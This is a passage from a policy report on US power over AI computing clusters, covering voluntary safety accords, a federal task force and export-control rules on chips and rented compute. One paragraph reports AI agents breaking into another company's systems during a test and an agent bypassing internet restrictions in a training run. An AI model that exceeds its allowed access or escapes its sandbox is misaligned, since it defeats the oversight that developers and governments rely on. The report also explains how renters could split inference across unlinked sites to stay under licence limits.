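Two older laws come closer to authorising a takeover. Under section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, the president can take possession of a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. But the section covers "articles or materials", and it is doubtful that a training run is either. The Communications Act lets the president close or take control of facilities for wire communication once he proclaims a state or threat of war. The government could argue that a data centre is such a facility, though the owner would surely dispute this. The government would have to compensate the owner under either law.

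### What the companies have agreed to do

In practice the Trump administration relies on voluntary cooperation. EO 14409 is voluntary, and so is the accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump calls the accord "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

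At a meeting on 3 December, the companies that had signed the accord agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date.

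These promises concern the behaviour of models, and the signatories are mainly developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX), along with Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic use three of the five largest sites, but Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft, which own the chips there, have not signed. An auditor who found a serious problem with a model could report it to the developer's board, but the accord gives the government no agreement with the company that could cut off the chips.

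Trump also created a task force in October, the Super Intelligence Force, named after his administration's new official term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It commissioned a report on risks and did not discuss new laws at its first meeting. One of its vice chairs is building a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches and hacks. The charter proposes to examine whether such warnings should be compulsory, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

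The force's first case involved Anthropic, whose AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August. Clayton said officials told the company to help the affected organisations and patch their systems, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A company that wants export licences and federal goodwill has reason to comply with such a demand even if no statute requires it. But a later administration can drop the demand as easily as this one made it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has criticised the force for lacking a durable strategy with authority from Congress.

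The laboratories themselves imposed the largest interruptions to training in 2026. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a test. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent bypassed the internet restrictions in a training run, and the company announced a wider pause covering its most capable models.

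Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. By December OpenAI had released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to thezvi's AI newsletter, *AI #197*. The pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop a large run quickly, but much weaker evidence that it would do so if a rival were close behind or only the government were worried.

### Stopping construction, or something narrower?

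Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want Congress to pause the construction of new data centres until national safeguards protect workers, consumers and the environment. Most lawmakers in both parties have rejected a moratorium, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium*. The interior secretary, Doug Burgum, compared it to waving a "surrender flag" to China. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned of lost jobs, lost tax revenue and slower internet services.

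A moratorium on new data centres would be a very indirect way to control AI training. It would leave existing clusters running and make them more valuable, because their owners would face no new competitors at home. Developers could still train more capable models on the chips they have, or rent capacity abroad. A moratorium would do more to address electricity prices and water use, which are a large part of what voters object to. A pause on grid connections has the same limits, and companies with their own generators may be able to build anyway. Seven large companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, have already promised Trump that they will build or buy new power generation for their data centres.

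The new Congress is more likely to legislate on models. Trahan is revising her bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand safety reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict. In June, she and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft that would have stopped states from regulating the development of frontier models at all, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A business group, the Leadership Now Project, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe.

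Senator Mark Warner's bill on frontier models would require developers to hand over the weights and the software needed to run the model. A company that refused could face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. But King & Spalding point out that the National Security Agency could not block a release or insist on changes.

Trump can veto any of these bills. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need the votes of 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin therefore thinks a strong standalone law is unlikely. He sees better chances for popular measures, such as protecting model weights from theft, and for provisions attached to bills that Congress has to pass.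 He thinks emergency shutdown mechanisms, or "kill switches", might also attract enough support, but he is less sure of that.

### Should the government run the clusters itself?

Some people think that rules for private companies will not be enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be running a project to build superhuman AI. Supporters of a state-led project mainly argue that a government could protect model weights from foreign spies better than a start-up can, that a single project could slow down for safety without losing ground to a domestic competitor, and that elected officials instead of company boards would make the decisions that affect everyone.

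The security argument has some force. Wiblin considers it entirely possible that China is stealing weights from American companies, which would give it fuller access to frontier models than the US government has. But he proposes a law that would make companies fix their security before they train more powerful models, and Congress could pass it without buying any chips.

Buying the chips that the five hyperscalers held at the end of 2025 would cost the government about $500 billion, not counting buildings, power plants or any growth since then. This estimate assumes that they held some 14 million H100-equivalents and values each at roughly $35,000, the cost per chip of the hardware in Colossus. A court might award the owners less, because newer chips cost less per unit of computing and older ones have lost value. The government would also have to keep running the cloud services that use the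 same machines and persuade the engineers to stay.

The more serious objection is political, and it applies whichever party is in power. A state monopoly would replace several competing companies, which can expose one another's failures, with a single chain of command under the president. The government would be developing the systems it is supposed to regulate. A president could also use them against domestic opponents, and courts or Congress might learn of it late if the project was secret.

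The government can lead an AI project without seizing private clusters. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced plans with Nvidia and Oracle for a system of 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. A public cluster gives officials expertise and a place to test models, but no authority over private clusters. If the main worry is an unsafe training run, a statutory power to pause that run would address it at far lower cost than nationalisation, and with less danger of abuse if a court had to review each order.

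### How much control comes with American soil?

American officials can reach clusters at home more easily than those in the Malaysian example, but they have fewer rules to enforce there. Federal marshals could be at Abilene within hours, and no foreign government could keep them out, but they would need a legal reason to enter. The Singapore firm needs the US government's permission to rent even a small cluster to a Chinese company, while an American company can start a far larger training run in Texas, for its own purposes, without asking any federal agency.

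The concentration of clusters in the United States therefore gives Congress more control than it gives the president. Congress could require a licence for large runs, and the government could enforce it because the owners' buildings, bank accounts and executives are mostly within reach of American courts. Until Congress does so, a president has to bargain using things companies want from him. This works well if a company needs a permit or an export licence, but badly if it can wait for the next election.

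## How do US export licences decide where clusters are built abroad?

BIS can often refuse permission for a large training cluster in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi, while no federal agency can do so for one in Texas. It influences where data centres are built mostly through delay and uncertainty, not by planning their locations. Developers commit to land, power and buildings long before the chips arrive, so a country where approval is slow or uncertain can lose projects to one where the supplier can ship without waiting for approval.

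### What BIS asks about a shipment

Whether a supplier needs a licence depends on four questions.

1. What is the item? The controls cover chips above certain performance limits, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology.
2. Where is it going? BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Group A:5 contains close partners, Groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise security or missile concerns, and Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China.
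3. Who will receive it, and who owns the recipient? Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS treats a Chinese company's subsidiary as Chinese wherever it is located.
4. What will the recipient do with it? A supplier that knows the chips will train models for Chinese military intelligence, for example, needs a licence whatever the destination.

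A Taiwanese manufacturer can ship servers with 10,000 H100s to a German company in Frankfurt without a US licence. If the buyer is the Frankfurt subsidiary of a Chinese company, the manufacturer needs a licence and will probably not get one. It also needs a licence to ship the servers to a Malaysian company in Johor, but not to ship them to Oracle at the same address.

BIS reviews a licence application with a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or no presumption, which it calls case-by-case review. The table shows the policy for the most capable chips since November 2026, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) describe it. A prohibited end use can create a further licence requirement in any of the places listed.

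| Destination | Who needs a licence | Starting point of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Close partners such as Germany and Japan | Companies with a parent in a restricted country | Denial |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | All except companies with an American headquarters or parent | Case by case |
| United Arab Emirates | All except parties on a BIS list | Approval |
| Other countries in Groups D:1 and D:4, such as Kazakhstan | All | Approval |
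| China and other restricted countries | All | Denial, with an exception for some less powerful chips for China |

On paper, a company in Singapore now faces a less favourable review than one in Kazakhstan, although Singapore has much closer ties to the United States. BIS considers the chance that chips will be re-exported, and Singapore handles far more of them.

### Why the limits on chips changed

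The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) introduced the first of these controls in October 2022, citing China's rapid progress in supercomputing and China's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. The rule restricted advanced chips, along with certain other goods meant for a supercomputer in China. It covered a chip only if the chip was fast at arithmetic and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The data speed condition made sense because training depends on fast links between chips.

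Nvidia designed chips that it could legally export to China by slowing the links between chips while keeping their processing speed. The A800 was an A100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, and the H800 was a similar version of the H100. Both were still very useful for training. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this route by removing link speed from the test for whether a chip needed a licence and relying on total processing performance (TPP). A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence regardless of its link speed.

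If the rules had limited only TPP, a designer could have split one powerful processor into several small ones, each under the limit, and sold the customer more of them. BIS therefore added a second measure, *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000 and an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 20. If it were split into eight equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 2,000 but the same density. The strictest control applies to chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800 if their density is at least 5.92, so it would cover all eight.

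The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to most countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, including the Gulf monarchies, and to companies elsewhere with a parent in a restricted country. This gave American officials a say in whether the Gulf could build large clusters.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the last days of the Biden administration, in January 2025, BIS tried to set limits for almost the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for the most capable chips everywhere and then relaxed the requirement by country. It created three tiers:

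- The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, had almost free access.
- Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, had a national cap.
- China and the other restricted countries remained largely cut off.

The basic cap for a country in the middle tier was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS could raise it to up to double that amount for a government that committed to protecting the chips in line with American security interests, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The Nusajaya data centre in Johor has enough IT power for about 326,000 H100s, more than six times the basic cap for all of Malaysia.

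BIS could approve a data-centre operator to get chips outside the national cap. Faegre Drinker (2025) describes two kinds of approval. A *universal validated end user*, which had to come from the United States or one of the 18 allies, could build around the world on a single authorisation. A *national validated end user* could come from any country outside the bottom tier, but its approval covered a particular location and had its own TPP limits. Applicants for both had to meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff. Universal operators also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before they moved chips between countries or built in a new one, so BIS would have known about many foreign clusters before they were built.

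The rule also limited where American companies could put chips they already owned. Under the text that CustomsMobile reproduces, a universal operator could place at most 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country there. An American operator also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. Google, with about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, could have placed up to 1.25 million in the middle tier, with no more than 350,000 in any one country there.

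According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while allowing large clusters to go to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. In the official text in the Federal Register, BIS stressed how quickly models were improving and how they helped laypeople write code or use specialised scientific tools. Restricting only direct sales to China is too narrow if a frontier cluster is dangerous in the wrong hands, because chips or finished models can reach China from a third country. The caps were also a bargaining tool, since a government could double its allowance by accepting American terms.

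Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, argued that the rule would restrict technology already common in gaming computers, do nothing for American security and push customers towards other suppliers. Some allies also complained. The rule put Germany in the top tier and Poland in the second, although goods move freely within the European Union.

Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest, but its point about other suppliers matters because a cap works only while buyers who reach it cannot get comparable chips elsewhere. In early 2025 Huawei made too few chips to supply China, let alone India or Brazil, so other suppliers were more likely to weaken the cap in later years than at the time.

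Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officials to ignore it, but it left the text in the regulations for another 18 months. According to Pillsbury, companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the press release announcing the change was itself a rule.

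The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed most of the rule's text on 19 November 2026. BIS says the rule "has never been enforced". That is fair for the tiers and caps, but BIS did use one leftover clause for the United Arab Emirates.

### Five countries and a monthly report

The November rule has no national caps. Suppliers can again ship to most friendly countries without a licence, as long as no company from a restricted country is behind the order. The exceptions are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk that chips will be diverted. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

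When BIS reviews an application for one of the five, it considers how good the country's own export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. A government can therefore improve its companies' chances by policing the trade. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion may also face import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the American system.

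Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need a licence in the five countries. Oracle can keep adding chips on Batam, while an Indonesian competitor on the same island has to wait for BIS to grant a licence. For a site like Nusajaya, where the owner of the chips is not publicly known, a supplier now has to identify the owner before it can tell whether it needs a licence.

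In return for the exemption, the exporter must report to BIS by the first business day of the month after each transaction, according to Katten. A new section of the export regulations, 743.10, governs these reports. Katten and A&O Shearman explain who must file but don't list what the reports must contain. Because each report is triggered by a shipment, it presumably identifies the goods and the recipient. For a separate exemption covering systems that recommend products or posts, Katten says the supplier must give BIS the customer's name, the TPP provided and the checks it carried out.

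A monthly shipment report would tell BIS roughly how many chips American companies are adding in the five countries. It would be a poor guide to what happens on them afterwards, because the exporter is often a chip or server supplier with no view of the owner's tenants. (The November rule deals with large Chinese tenants separately, through its limits on rented capacity.)

The first effects appeared within days. *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, describes shipments stalling while companies work out what information they need. Nvidia and other suppliers reportedly paused or reduced deliveries to Singapore, but the Singapore government said these reports were unconfirmed. A Singapore company also needs a licence to resell the chips locally or to the other four countries.

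American companies may lose their advantage. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) mentions recent comments by Trump about possible restrictions on data centres that American companies run abroad. It is unclear whether these restrictions will become policy, but if they did, his administration would revive one of the most intrusive parts of the rule it had just repealed.

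### The United Arab Emirates and the Gulf campuses

Lawyers disagree about whether the November rule added a sixth country, the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight call the licence requirement for the UAE new, but Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) had described such a requirement four months earlier. BIS's summary of the rule lists only the other five countries as new destinations.

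The licence requirement for chips sent to the UAE dates from 2023, but its legal basis has changed. It first applied because the country was in Group D:4. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE to Group A:5, citing its status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American security interests (*Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026). The move would normally have ended the requirement, but BIS kept it by relying on the worldwide licence clause that the unenforced Diffusion Rule had left in the regulations. BIS repealed that clause in November and had to replace it. A&O Shearman describes the replacement as a licence requirement for the UAE to the extent that the July rule would require one.

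Under the July rule, a supplier can ship without a licence if every final recipient and user in the UAE is on a list of approved parties. The list includes the UAE government, the Emirati companies G42 and Core42, and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Others can apply, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide. Approval does not remove the restrictions on Chinese-owned companies or military uses.

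This arrangement grew out of agreements that Trump made on a tour of the Gulf in May 2025. The largest was for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. G42 would build it, and American companies would run much of the computing. The UAE promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own, to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the chips from being diverted. Reuters reported at the time that a draft agreement would have let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building there.

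Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, made its own deals with American chip suppliers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. This initial allowance was small compared with the plans for Abu Dhabi.

Under an unusual ownership term added by the July rule, the approvals of G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless both become American companies by then. The deadline falls early in the construction of Stargate UAE, the part of the Abu Dhabi campus where G42 is to own the chips. If the site grows as fast as Epoch AI projected, most of its chips will probably arrive after the deadline.

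The project could continue even if the approval expired. Suppliers could apply for licences, with a presumption of approval, or an approved American company such as Oracle could own the chips instead. But BIS would again decide on each new batch. It has the most leverage over chips before they ship, since it cannot easily retrieve those already running in Abu Dhabi.

### H200 chips for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refuses to license advanced chips for China. In December 2025 Trump made an exception for Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, with a 25 per cent fee for the US government. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made this a rule in January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below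 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 16,000 and bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200, from the Blackwell generation, is excluded because its TPP is about 36,000.

The conditions, which appear in the Federal Register, were meant to protect American buyers as well as national security. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia delivered a million H200s to American customers for use there, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The exporter had to show that Chinese orders would not take factory capacity from American ones. The Chinese recipient had to check its own customers to keep prohibited organisations from using the chips remotely. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) also mentions a third-party review.

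Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Tencent and Alibaba are both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. If nearly all the chips were H200s, the approvals covered almost as much computing power as Chinese companies openly owned at the end of 2025, which was a little over a million H100-equivalents.

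None of the approved chips had shipped by that date. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China, which suggests that some went out between May and November, though Lau and colleagues give no number. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. Even if all of that came from H200s, at an assumed price of $30,000 each, Nvidia would have sold about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

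Approval in Washington was evidently not enough to produce large sales. Chinese authorities had been pressing companies to buy domestic chips. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. He blames American controls for giving Chinese suppliers their opening. That may explain how the growth began, but it is a weaker explanation for early 2026, when American officials were approving the export of hundreds of thousands of H200s.

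The public learned the details when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing records on 19 November, six months after the date they cover. Members of Congress who opposed the sales wanted earlier notice and a firmer limit.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act and the defence bill

Mast had proposed such a limit in the AI OVERWATCH Act. The version under debate in January 2026 would have required licences for advanced chips bound for China, Russia and other countries of concern. It would also have required notice to Congress before BIS approved those licences, under a procedure modelled on the one for major arms sales. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, endorsed a post criticising the bill as an attempt to limit Trump's authority.

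The arms-sales model keeps Congress informed about sales but gives it little power to stop them. Congress can vote to disapprove a sale, but the president can veto the resolution, and Congress has never stopped a sale this way. Under a similar procedure for chips, members would have learned of the H200 approvals months earlier, but they would probably have needed two-thirds majorities in both chambers to block them.

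The bill now includes an outright ban. Eastland reports that it would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues, describing revised language from November, call the ban permanent. Eastland's account is probably more reliable because it is slightly later and follows the negotiations over the final text.

A ban in law would have little immediate effect on sales, because Blackwell chips already exceed the total processing performance limit for case-by-case review. But the Bureau of Industry and Security set that limit by regulation in January and could raise it the same way. The ban would prevent the president from using that option while it was in force. As Eastland describes it, the ban would not cover the H200.

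According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the White House added provisions against Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centres, but had not endorsed the bill by early November. A year earlier, White House opposition and Nvidia's lobbying had helped to remove another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the annual defence bill after the Senate had passed it. The act would have given American buyers priority in buying advanced chips.

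This time the AI OVERWATCH Act is in the negotiated package with the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track exported AI chips' locations or monitor stocks of the chips. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both support adding chip restrictions.

Townhall's author wants Congress to leave all three out. In 1998 he voted for a defence bill that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US controls, and the American industry lost business. The comparison is a fair warning about the long run, but it fits AI chips less well today because the foreign direct product rule can cover even a chip with no American parts.

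In early December, negotiators expected to publish the package within days, but both chambers still had to vote on it. Until Trump signs it, the limits on chips for China remain BIS regulations, which his administration can change without Congress.

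## Can US rules reach computing power that is rented instead of shipped?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent time on them in a third country. Since 19 November, large rentals of this kind have needed a licence from BIS, even if the chips were installed years ago. BIS cannot switch those chips off, so its power over the data centres depends on their need for new ones. It may also lack the legal authority to require these licences, because Congress has not passed the bill that would clearly have granted it.

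### Why renting was not exporting

Export law mainly covers goods, software and technology that move from one place or user to another. BIS had long advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as WilmerHale quotes it.

The advice became much more important after October 2023, when BIS restricted shipments of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that this wording did not expressly cover a data centre that bought chips for itself and sold the computing time to a Chinese customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips. Some of those chips were probably smuggled on to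 China, but companies had less reason to smuggle chips that they could apparently rent legally.

The Trump administration at first left the gap open. In May 2025 it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, whose controls on AI models would have limited such rentals. In 2026 the Commerce Department said it would enforce the licence requirement for chips going to Chinese companies' operations abroad, but data centres could keep using the chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not openly buy H100s but could apparently still rent them from a Malaysian company.

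### What the November rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the new control in section 744.24 of the export regulations. It is an *end-use control*, so whether a supplier needs a licence depends on what the recipient will do with the goods. A supplier needs one if it knows that advanced chips, or servers containing them, are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million *aggregate TPP* to or for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips. The bureau decides applications case by case.

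The control applies in Frankfurt as well as in Johor, and WilmerHale notes that it has no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad. Oracle can put chips in its own site on Batam without a licence, but it would need one to rent a large block of them to a Chinese company.

Shipments were easier to regulate than chips that were already abroad and might never cross another border. BIS reached those chips by treating a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as an in-country transfer, which export rules already covered. When a data centre takes on a large Chinese tenant, its chips therefore legally count as transferred even though nobody has moved them. The owner or operator needs the licence, even if another company imported the chips.

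Data centres in the United States appear to fall outside the control, since chips that stay in the country are not exports. An American company in Ohio could apparently rent 2,000 H100s to an ordinary Chinese customer without the licence that a Malaysian company would need. Other restrictions, such as those on support for Chinese military intelligence, may still apply. Commerce might have learned about the Ohio company's customer through the draft identity checks for cloud customers, but these never became a final rule.

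### How much is 12 million TPP?

An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

- 757 H100s: 11,984,824 TPP, just under the limit
- 758 H100s: 12,000,656 TPP, just over it

Nvidia's newer B200 chips have about 36,000 TPP each, so 334 of them are enough. A block of 758 H100s fills 95 servers, which draw a little under one megawatt. The Nusajaya data centre in Johor has enough power for about 430 such blocks, and satellite images would not show which of them were rented to Chinese customers.

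The 2024 reporting proposal would have applied to American clusters of about 100,000 H100s, some 130 times the new limit. Their owners would only have had to notify BIS and answer questions, whereas the operator of a foreign data centre has to ask for permission. WilmerHale calls the limit "notably low" and points out that even the AI Diffusion Rule let companies export low-volume orders of more than twice that size without a licence.

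A customer just below the limit could not train a frontier model in any useful time, but it could do a lot else. If the chips average 40 per cent of their rated speed, 757 H100s can perform 10²³ operations, more than it took to train AlphaFold 2, in about four days. They could also run about 20 copies of a large model that needs a few dozen chips per copy.

BIS justifies the control by citing the dangers of both training and running advanced models, including cyber-espionage, weapons development and disinformation. The limit makes more sense as a restriction on running models than on training the largest ones. But it also restricts ordinary business, since a Chinese insurer that runs a busy customer-service assistant abroad might need 800 H100s.

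BIS is less clear about whose use counts towards the limit. It refers to computing power for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in others. Suppose four unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 200 H100s from the same data centre. Each has access to 3.2 million TPP, but together they have 12.7 million. WilmerHale's summary suggests that BIS adds up their computing power, whereas National Law Review describes access for a single company. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious operator will use the combined total.

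### Linked sites and customers' customers

BIS counts the chips in "linked data centers" together, so that an operator can't stay under the limit by giving a customer 700 chips at each of several linked sites. Morrison Foerster describes these centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the Singapore firm in the Malaysian example ran a second site on Batam through the same system, 400 H100s at each site would count as 800.

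The 2024 proposal set a minimum network speed for machines to count as one cluster. The November definition depends instead on what the network does, so a cloud company that routinely moves jobs and data between countries could have much of its foreign network counted as one data centre. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider whether to separate the computing capacity for restricted customers from the rest.

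The limit is harder to evade for training than for inference. Chips at different sites have to exchange results to train one model, and a network that allows this probably also makes the sites count together towards the limit. A company that only wants to answer users' questions can run separate copies of its model. It could rent 750 H100s at each of ten unlinked data centres, 7,500 in all, without exceeding the limit at any site.

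The ultimate-parent test stops a Chinese group from avoiding the control by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The test gives a less clear answer for a start-up that moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore and has no parent company. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the control more broadly, as covering companies that Chinese individuals or organisations own or control. BIS's summary of the licence requirement mentions only headquarters and ultimate parents, but tells suppliers to look into ownership and control. A supplier that finds a Chinese majority shareholder behind a Singapore start-up would be unwise to treat the order as routine.

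The words "to or for" extend the control beyond the direct customer. Suppose the Singapore firm rents 1,000 H100s to a Japanese software company, which uses them to train a model for a Chinese carmaker. Katten and Jones Day both report that the rule covers customers that train or supply models for restricted companies. The rental therefore needs a licence if the Singapore firm knows about the arrangement, even though no Chinese company has an account at the data centre.

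This is far more than data centre operators normally know about their tenants' customers. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they now need.

### What suppliers have to ask

In export law, *knowledge* includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can need a licence even if nobody has told it about a Chinese tenant. BIS expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. Even when a shipment does not need a licence, the supplier must warn the recipient that a later change to restricted use would need one.

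A supplier that needs a licence only if it knows about restricted tenants would normally have a reason not to ask, which BIS tries to remove. WilmerHale and Katten say that the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use if a data centre refuses or is "unable to provide" enough information. National Law Review and Jones Day call the missing information a warning sign that the supplier has to resolve before it ships. The difference may matter to a supplier with other good evidence about the customers. A supplier without such evidence has to hold back the shipment on either reading, and a confidentiality clause in the tenant's contract is little help.

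Most of these records stay in the companies' files. BIS sees them if it investigates or asks for them in a licence application, so the rule doesn't give it a complete list of who is renting what. BIS may also use its own intelligence to tell a company that specified items need a licence for certain customers, without first proving what the company knew. Checking whether the customers' answers are true is a separate problem for officials.

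The Federal Register (2026) terms for H200 sales to China already required the buyer to screen its remote users. The November rule extends this kind of check to data centres worldwide and makes Chinese ownership itself a reason to apply for a licence.

One large group of users, those running *commercial recommender systems*, is exempt. These systems suggest products, videos or other content to customers, and BIS does not consider them a comparable security threat. The exporter must report the arrangement, and the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose. A Chinese online shop could rent 5,000 H100s to rank its products, but it would lose the exemption if it also used them to write product descriptions, because the definition excludes systems that generate new content. The same chips can do both jobs, so the exemption depends heavily on what the operator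 can learn about its tenant.

### The Malaysian example

Suppose the Singapore firm has one Chinese customer and 10,000 H100s in its Malaysian data centre, all installed before November 2026. The table shows how the firm's position changes with the size and purpose of the rental.

| The Chinese company rents | Aggregate TPP | Position of the Singapore firm |
|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s | 11.1 million | Needs no licence for the rental |
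| 2,000 H100s | 31.7 million | Needs a licence to continue |
| 6,000 H100s | 95.0 million | Needs a licence, and the original chip shipment may have broken an older rule |
| 2,000 H100s, only to recommend products | 31.7 million | Probably exempt, if the exporter reports it |

The firm is renting out 2,000 chips, so it must obtain the licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect. An application that BIS has not yet decided may not be enough. The firm could instead cut the tenant back to 757 chips, as long as no other restricted customer at that site or a linked site takes the total over the limit.

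If the firm does neither, BIS says it will "face future export restrictions", which is an odd sanction for running without a licence. WilmerHale could not find which existing prohibition the licence would lift, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule leaves open which arrangements qualify for the 90 days. In practice, the firm could keep its tenant but might not get another Nvidia server.

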